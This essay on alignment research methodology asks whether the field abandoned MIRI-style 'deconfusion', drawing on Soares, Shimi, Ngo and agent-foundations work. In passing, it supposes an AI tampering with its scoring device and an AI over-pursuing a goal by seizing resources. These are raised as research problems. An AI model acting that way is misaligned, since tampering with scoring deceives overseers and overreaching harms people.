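In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares explained that MIRI looked for confusions by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. In one such simpler challenge, you have a computer the size of Jupiter and want only for the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. That much computing power could solve many problems by brute force. To answer questions about pictures, for example, the computer could run a version of AIXI limited to programs of a certain length and give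 the answers it predicts will score highest.

This works only if something supplies a score and the computer can't tamper with the scoring device. Nothing supplies a score for diamond, so the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. But the programs it tries are only instructions that happen to give the right predictions, and nothing marks which part represents an atom. The computer would also have to keep recognising diamond after discovering that atoms consist of smaller particles. A bigger computer doesn't help with either problem, so Soares concluded that people were missing some concepts.

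His essay also gives an example of someone supplying the missing concept. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a calculating machine couldn't play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no move in chess necessarily follows another. In 1950, 46 years before a computer beat the world champion, Shannon showed the mistake by describing how to search a tree of moves. A machine can follow fixed steps to compare the moves open to it, even though the rules of chess don't force any particular one.

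Soares's essays suggest three tests for later research. Does it start from a confusion, such as a question that would remain even with unlimited computing power? Do the researchers accept that they may go years without results? Do they refuse to justify the work by its near-term uses?

A project that is making no progress can easily pass the second and third tests, since it has no results or uses. Passing them should therefore count in a program's favour only if it also passes the first. Even then, the tests concern researchers' aims. To judge whether they have succeeded, one should ask whether a newcomer who learns their concepts stops making a particular mistake, as Soares did with infinity.

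The second test was hard even for MIRI to pass. In the same 2018 essay, Soares wrote that speed was essential because powerful AI might arrive soon, and MIRI later stopped the work because it was too slow.

### Why a formal definition isn't enough

Adam Shimi (2021), in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, warns against judging whether the newer mathematics serves deconfusion simply by looking for exact definitions and theorems. He trained in theoretical computer science, where a proof settles the matter, and moved to a subject where an argument can fail when a colleague asks what one of its terms means. He says it is tempting to write down a definition quickly and then study the definition instead of the idea. He admits that he did this with goal-directedness, and credits Wentworth with pointing it out.

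Suppose a theorist defines a system as having a goal if it returns to the same state whenever something disturbs it. She can prove many correct theorems about such systems, but they will be about stability rather than goals. A thermostat meets the definition, as she intended, but so does a marble in a bowl, because it rolls back to the bottom. A chess program that is trying to win doesn't meet it, because it has no position to which it always returns.

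A commenter, evidently Wentworth, recommends working through at least three uses of a concept, as different from one another as possible, before trying to unify them. He compares this to locating a point on a map by taking bearings from several places. If the theorist had considered the thermostat, the marble and the chess program, she would have noticed her mistake before she proved anything.

Shimi also thinks researchers borrow the wrong standards from mathematics. Mathematicians admire sophisticated objects, elegance and generality, but in his experience most deconfusion needs only things like graphs, probability distributions and some basic geometry. If an elegant definition leaves out something important about the concept, he would choose the less elegant one. He mentions Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as a possible exception because it uses fairly advanced mathematics (measure theory and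 functional analysis), but he didn't know whether simpler mathematics would have been enough.

In a related forum exchange, one participant defended formalization as a check on understanding, arguing that if you think you understand a concept but can't write a program that has the property, you may be less clear about it than you believe. The other replied that people in alignment already use several valuable concepts, such as deception, without a complete formal definition. By the end, both accepted that someone who completely understands a concept should be able to formalize it, and that partial understanding is useful before then.

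John Maxwell's comment on Bensinger's 2018 post *On MIRI's New Research Directions* supports the second participant. Maxwell pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Finding that $x^2 - 4x$ is lowest at $x = 2$ changes nothing in the world, whereas a company that optimizes its profits may change a great deal. Soares had admitted in the essay that he couldn't explain "optimization" without taking care to avoid nonsense. Maxwell's distinction removes some of the confusion and doesn't require a theorem.

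Philosophers have met the same difficulty outside AI. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) discusses Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing a vague concept with an exact one. The exact concept should resemble the old one but also be more fruitful, and these requirements can conflict. A definition of "goal" that agrees with everything people already say about goals may preserve their confusion, but one that departs too far from what they say may no longer be about goals.

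### The case that the aim was lost

Ngo claims that most alignment research no longer aims at the kind of scientific progress that comes from new concepts. In the second part of *What just happened?*, he blames the habit of justifying research by its expected impact. He contrasts this habit with Soares's question, and with a 2018 dialogue in which the character who speaks for Yudkowsky repeatedly warns against drawing direct links from MIRI's research to its applications. According to Ngo, researchers at first gave little weight to whether their work helped alignment more than AI development, but this consideration became far more important as the field adopted the reasoning of effective altruism.

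Ngo's main objection to this reasoning is that it's too flexible. The future could go many ways, so researchers can usually find one in which the project they want to do helps. Around 2021, OpenAI was developing WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. As Ngo remembers it, the project's leader called it alignment research roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined, and the project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

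He also quotes an early Anthropic paper which argued that researchers who can try to address a problem directly need a good excuse for not doing so. Capable language models now existed, so Anthropic's researchers thought it was time to work on alignment directly. Soares did almost the reverse, replacing the real problem with a simpler one about diamonds because failing at the simple one would reveal what people didn't understand.

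Expected impact is also hard to estimate for work that starts from a confusion, because a researcher has to say what she might find and how someone would use it. Soares thought that alignment researchers couldn't yet state their problem precisely, and that doing so would be a large part of solving it. A researcher who must describe the benefits in advance will therefore tend to choose a problem that people already know how to describe.

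Ngo considers it a significant mistake that he and others, including the large funder Open Philanthropy, pushed alignment researchers to engage with the concepts of machine learning (*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, 2026). In 2018, Soares had given a reason to worry about this. He thought early scientific work often came from isolated people because they could develop a new way of dividing up a subject without constantly translating it into other people's terms.

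Funding may have reinforced the change. One commenter on *What just happened?* said that relying on one major funder had distorted the field. Ngo answered that the number of funders mattered less than how far this one's agenda conflicted with that of the field's founders. Open Philanthropy's staff had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed cases for MIRI's research, but the results neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded the staff, who relied instead on a simpler argument for basic science. A funder who required a detailed case would probably have chosen other work, since even sympathetic readers had this much trouble writing one.

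### Objections to Ngo's account

Another commenter on Ngo's retrospective thought that some technical research seemed "real", and listed computational mechanics, singular learning theory, the beginnings of a game theory for many agents, and attempts to define agents with causal graphs. Ngo likes these too, but he replied that nobody had promoted them as prosaic alignment, that none of them required hands-on work with language models, and that he would count the last two as agent foundations. With this reply he defends his criticism of prosaic alignment, but he also concedes that people are still looking for new concepts, some of them with the newer mathematics.

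Ngo's claim was only about most research, so he can concede that some work on deconfusion continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field grows from 20 people to 1,000, while the number working on deconfusion grows from 15 to 50. The number of people pursuing the aim has more than tripled, but their share has fallen from 75% to 5%. Someone looking at the whole field would say that it had lost the aim, even though the group pursuing it had grown. Examples of continuing work therefore can't refute Ngo's claim.

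His explanation is easier to dispute. One commenter suggested that researchers advanced AI much more than alignment simply because AI was easier to advance, especially while systems were weak. If so, a community that never estimated its impact might have produced the same result. Another pointed out that engineering makes sense if AI improves gradually, because people can then correct their methods as they go. On this view, researchers had a good reason to turn away from basic concepts and didn't have to deceive themselves to do so.

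Refusing to argue from consequences doesn't prevent self-deception either. A commenter summarising a conversation with Ngo suggested that people may find it harder to rationalise around fixed principles, but another answered that they can also choose whichever principles suit them. Similarly, a theorist who enjoys a puzzle can call it deconfusion without making any forecast of its benefits that others could check. A third commenter replied that principles are harder to twist than forecasts once a community has settled on them, because forecasts change with every piece of news. That helps only if the community agrees on which confusions are worth clearing up.

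Ngo proposes that people decide as if they were choosing for a much wider group than themselves, and prefer research that would reward deep investigation over work that helps a little at the margin. This would favour deconfusion, but it requires judging which subjects are deep, and an earlier critic of Ngo's views on science thought such judgements were often wrong. The critic expected most great discoveries, if traced back far enough, to include a crucial step that hadn't looked like the right kind of idea at the time. An experiment on a chatbot could turn out to be such a step.

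### The case that it survived

Some people still state the aim in almost the same words as MIRI. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, writes in *Deconfusion* that becoming less confused is one of the field's main goals. It says researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have certain provable properties, but haven't succeeded yet because they are still too confused. Admitting this confusion is close to Soares's attitude, but the confidence that a formal object must exist is closer to the attitude Shimi warned about. A researcher with that confidence needs some way to discover that she is wrong.

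One forum commenter goes further and argues that researchers should study agents as a subject in their own right. Most climate scientists may have chosen their field to reduce the harm from climate change, but their daily work is to understand the climate, and their journals don't reject papers for having no obvious use. The commenter thinks agent foundations should similarly ask how goals work, how stable they are, and whether a system can pursue something hard but only within limits. Other fields, in constant contact with this one, would study what humans want and how to give those goals to an AI.

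This passes the third test without giving up on usefulness. The commenter describes two loops. In the outer loop, a scientist chooses a problem because the answer might help, and keeps checking whether she still believes this. In the inner loop, she only tries to understand the problem. In these terms, Ngo's complaint is that people ran the outer loop so often that they had no time for the inner one.

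Former MIRI researchers have also continued deconfusion work. Sam Eisenstat's condensation is a theory of concepts that treats them roughly as a filing system, where a good arrangement minimizes how much you read to answer each question. Suppose one record contains the bits $A$ and $C$, another contains $B$ and $C$, and the three bits are independent. If you keep everything in one file, you read three bits to recover either record, although each contains only two. If you keep a file for each record, you read four bits to recover both, although together they contain only three distinct bits. If you keep separate files for $A$, $B$ and $C$, you read two bits for either record and three for both, which is the minimum in each case.

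The best arrangement gives the shared bit its own file because of how the information overlaps, not because anyone decided that $C$ was important. A theory like this could help explain when two minds will form the same concepts, which is also Wentworth's question. The work starts from a real confusion, since people often say that an AI "has" a concept such as honesty without being able to say what that means.

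Demski's work on trust between agents clearly passes the tests. It starts from MIRI's old question about trusting a smarter successor, and more computing power wouldn't settle that question, because the successor could have more too. Soares reported in 2018 that he had found a solution to the original mathematical version, but Demski was still working on the subject in 2024. The solution would have been a natural place to stop if the formal puzzle had been the point. Demski has accepted years of slow progress and doesn't offer a tool that anyone could use soon.

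But Eisenstat and Demski learned this way of working at MIRI, so their persistence is weak evidence that the aim spread to anyone else. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is better evidence, because it belongs to the newer mathematics and she has little patience with how MIRI worked. It begins with the question of what a reasoner should believe when none of its hypotheses is true. An agent like Emmy would face this question even with unlimited computing power, because her computer would be part of the world she has to model.

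Kosoy has also spent years on her agenda without tying it to the AI systems that companies are building, so infra-Bayesianism passes the other tests. Its weakness is that its concepts are hard to communicate. Few people can read the full theory, and even Shimi said he hadn't mastered it. The basic idea of leaving open what you can't model is much easier to learn, and it is enough to correct the mistake of thinking that a rational agent must have a probability for everything.

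Computational mechanics fails the tests as a program but has still reduced confusion. Shai and colleagues began with an exact theory of prediction, got a result within one paper, and mentioned practical benefits for interpreting language models. People had long argued about whether a network trained to predict the next symbol has a model of the world, often without agreeing on what that would mean. For simple processes, the belief states give "model of the world" a meaning that anyone can check. Researchers can evidently deconfuse a subject without making that their aim, so the field may have lost less than the decline in the number who profess that aim suggests.

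### Confusion with no destination

Ngo wants the alignment community to stop and admit that it doesn't yet know how to solve the problem. He accepts that people find it hard to leave one worldview before they have another, but thinks open-ended thinking is most valuable at exactly that time. Researchers would need to be willing to stay confused for a while.

In a 2023 forum conversation about how to build up agent foundations, the participants discussed mentoring and grants, and hoped to find newcomers with entirely new agendas. A reader complained that nobody was looking at the technical problems, and called the wish for totally new and obscure agendas a kind of helplessness that the situation didn't justify. The reader also asked how anyone could be interested in the subject without some view on which problems are interesting. One of the participants agreed.

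The reader suggested starting with a list of problems, and gave goals with limited scope as an example. Someone who wants a cup of tea makes one and stops, without taking over the water supply to guarantee the next cup. Humans often have such goals, but nobody can say exactly what a goal of this kind is, and an AI that had them might be easier to correct. This is still a confusion in Soares's sense, but a researcher who starts from it can tell whether she is making progress, because she knows what she wants to understand and why it matters for AI.

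Nora Ammann has warned that researchers can also be drawn into puzzles about agency that are unrelated to AI risk. Such a puzzle may pass all three tests, since it can begin with a real confusion, take years and have no use. Philosophy has many puzzles like this. The climate scientist's outer loop is meant to catch this mistake, but it works only if the theorist is willing to drop a puzzle she enjoys.

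In 2025 another forum writer compared alignment to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this comparison, most current research is like making better sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability research is like learning to grind stone, which could eventually lead to lenses and telescopes. Most agent foundations research is like mathematicians amusing themselves. The writer considered this healthy and said it eventually leads to calculus, which a rocket engineer needs, but only after a very long time. The writer thought there might be a quicker route, but didn't know what it was and knew of no one who did.

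The history of Greek mathematics fits the comparison well. Apollonius studied the ellipse in about 200 BC, and Johannes Kepler used it to describe the orbit of Mars in 1609. Apollonius couldn't have justified his work by its value to astronomers, and a patron who demanded that he do so would have lost something important. But the patron also couldn't have distinguished the ellipse from the curves that never proved to describe anything in the sky.
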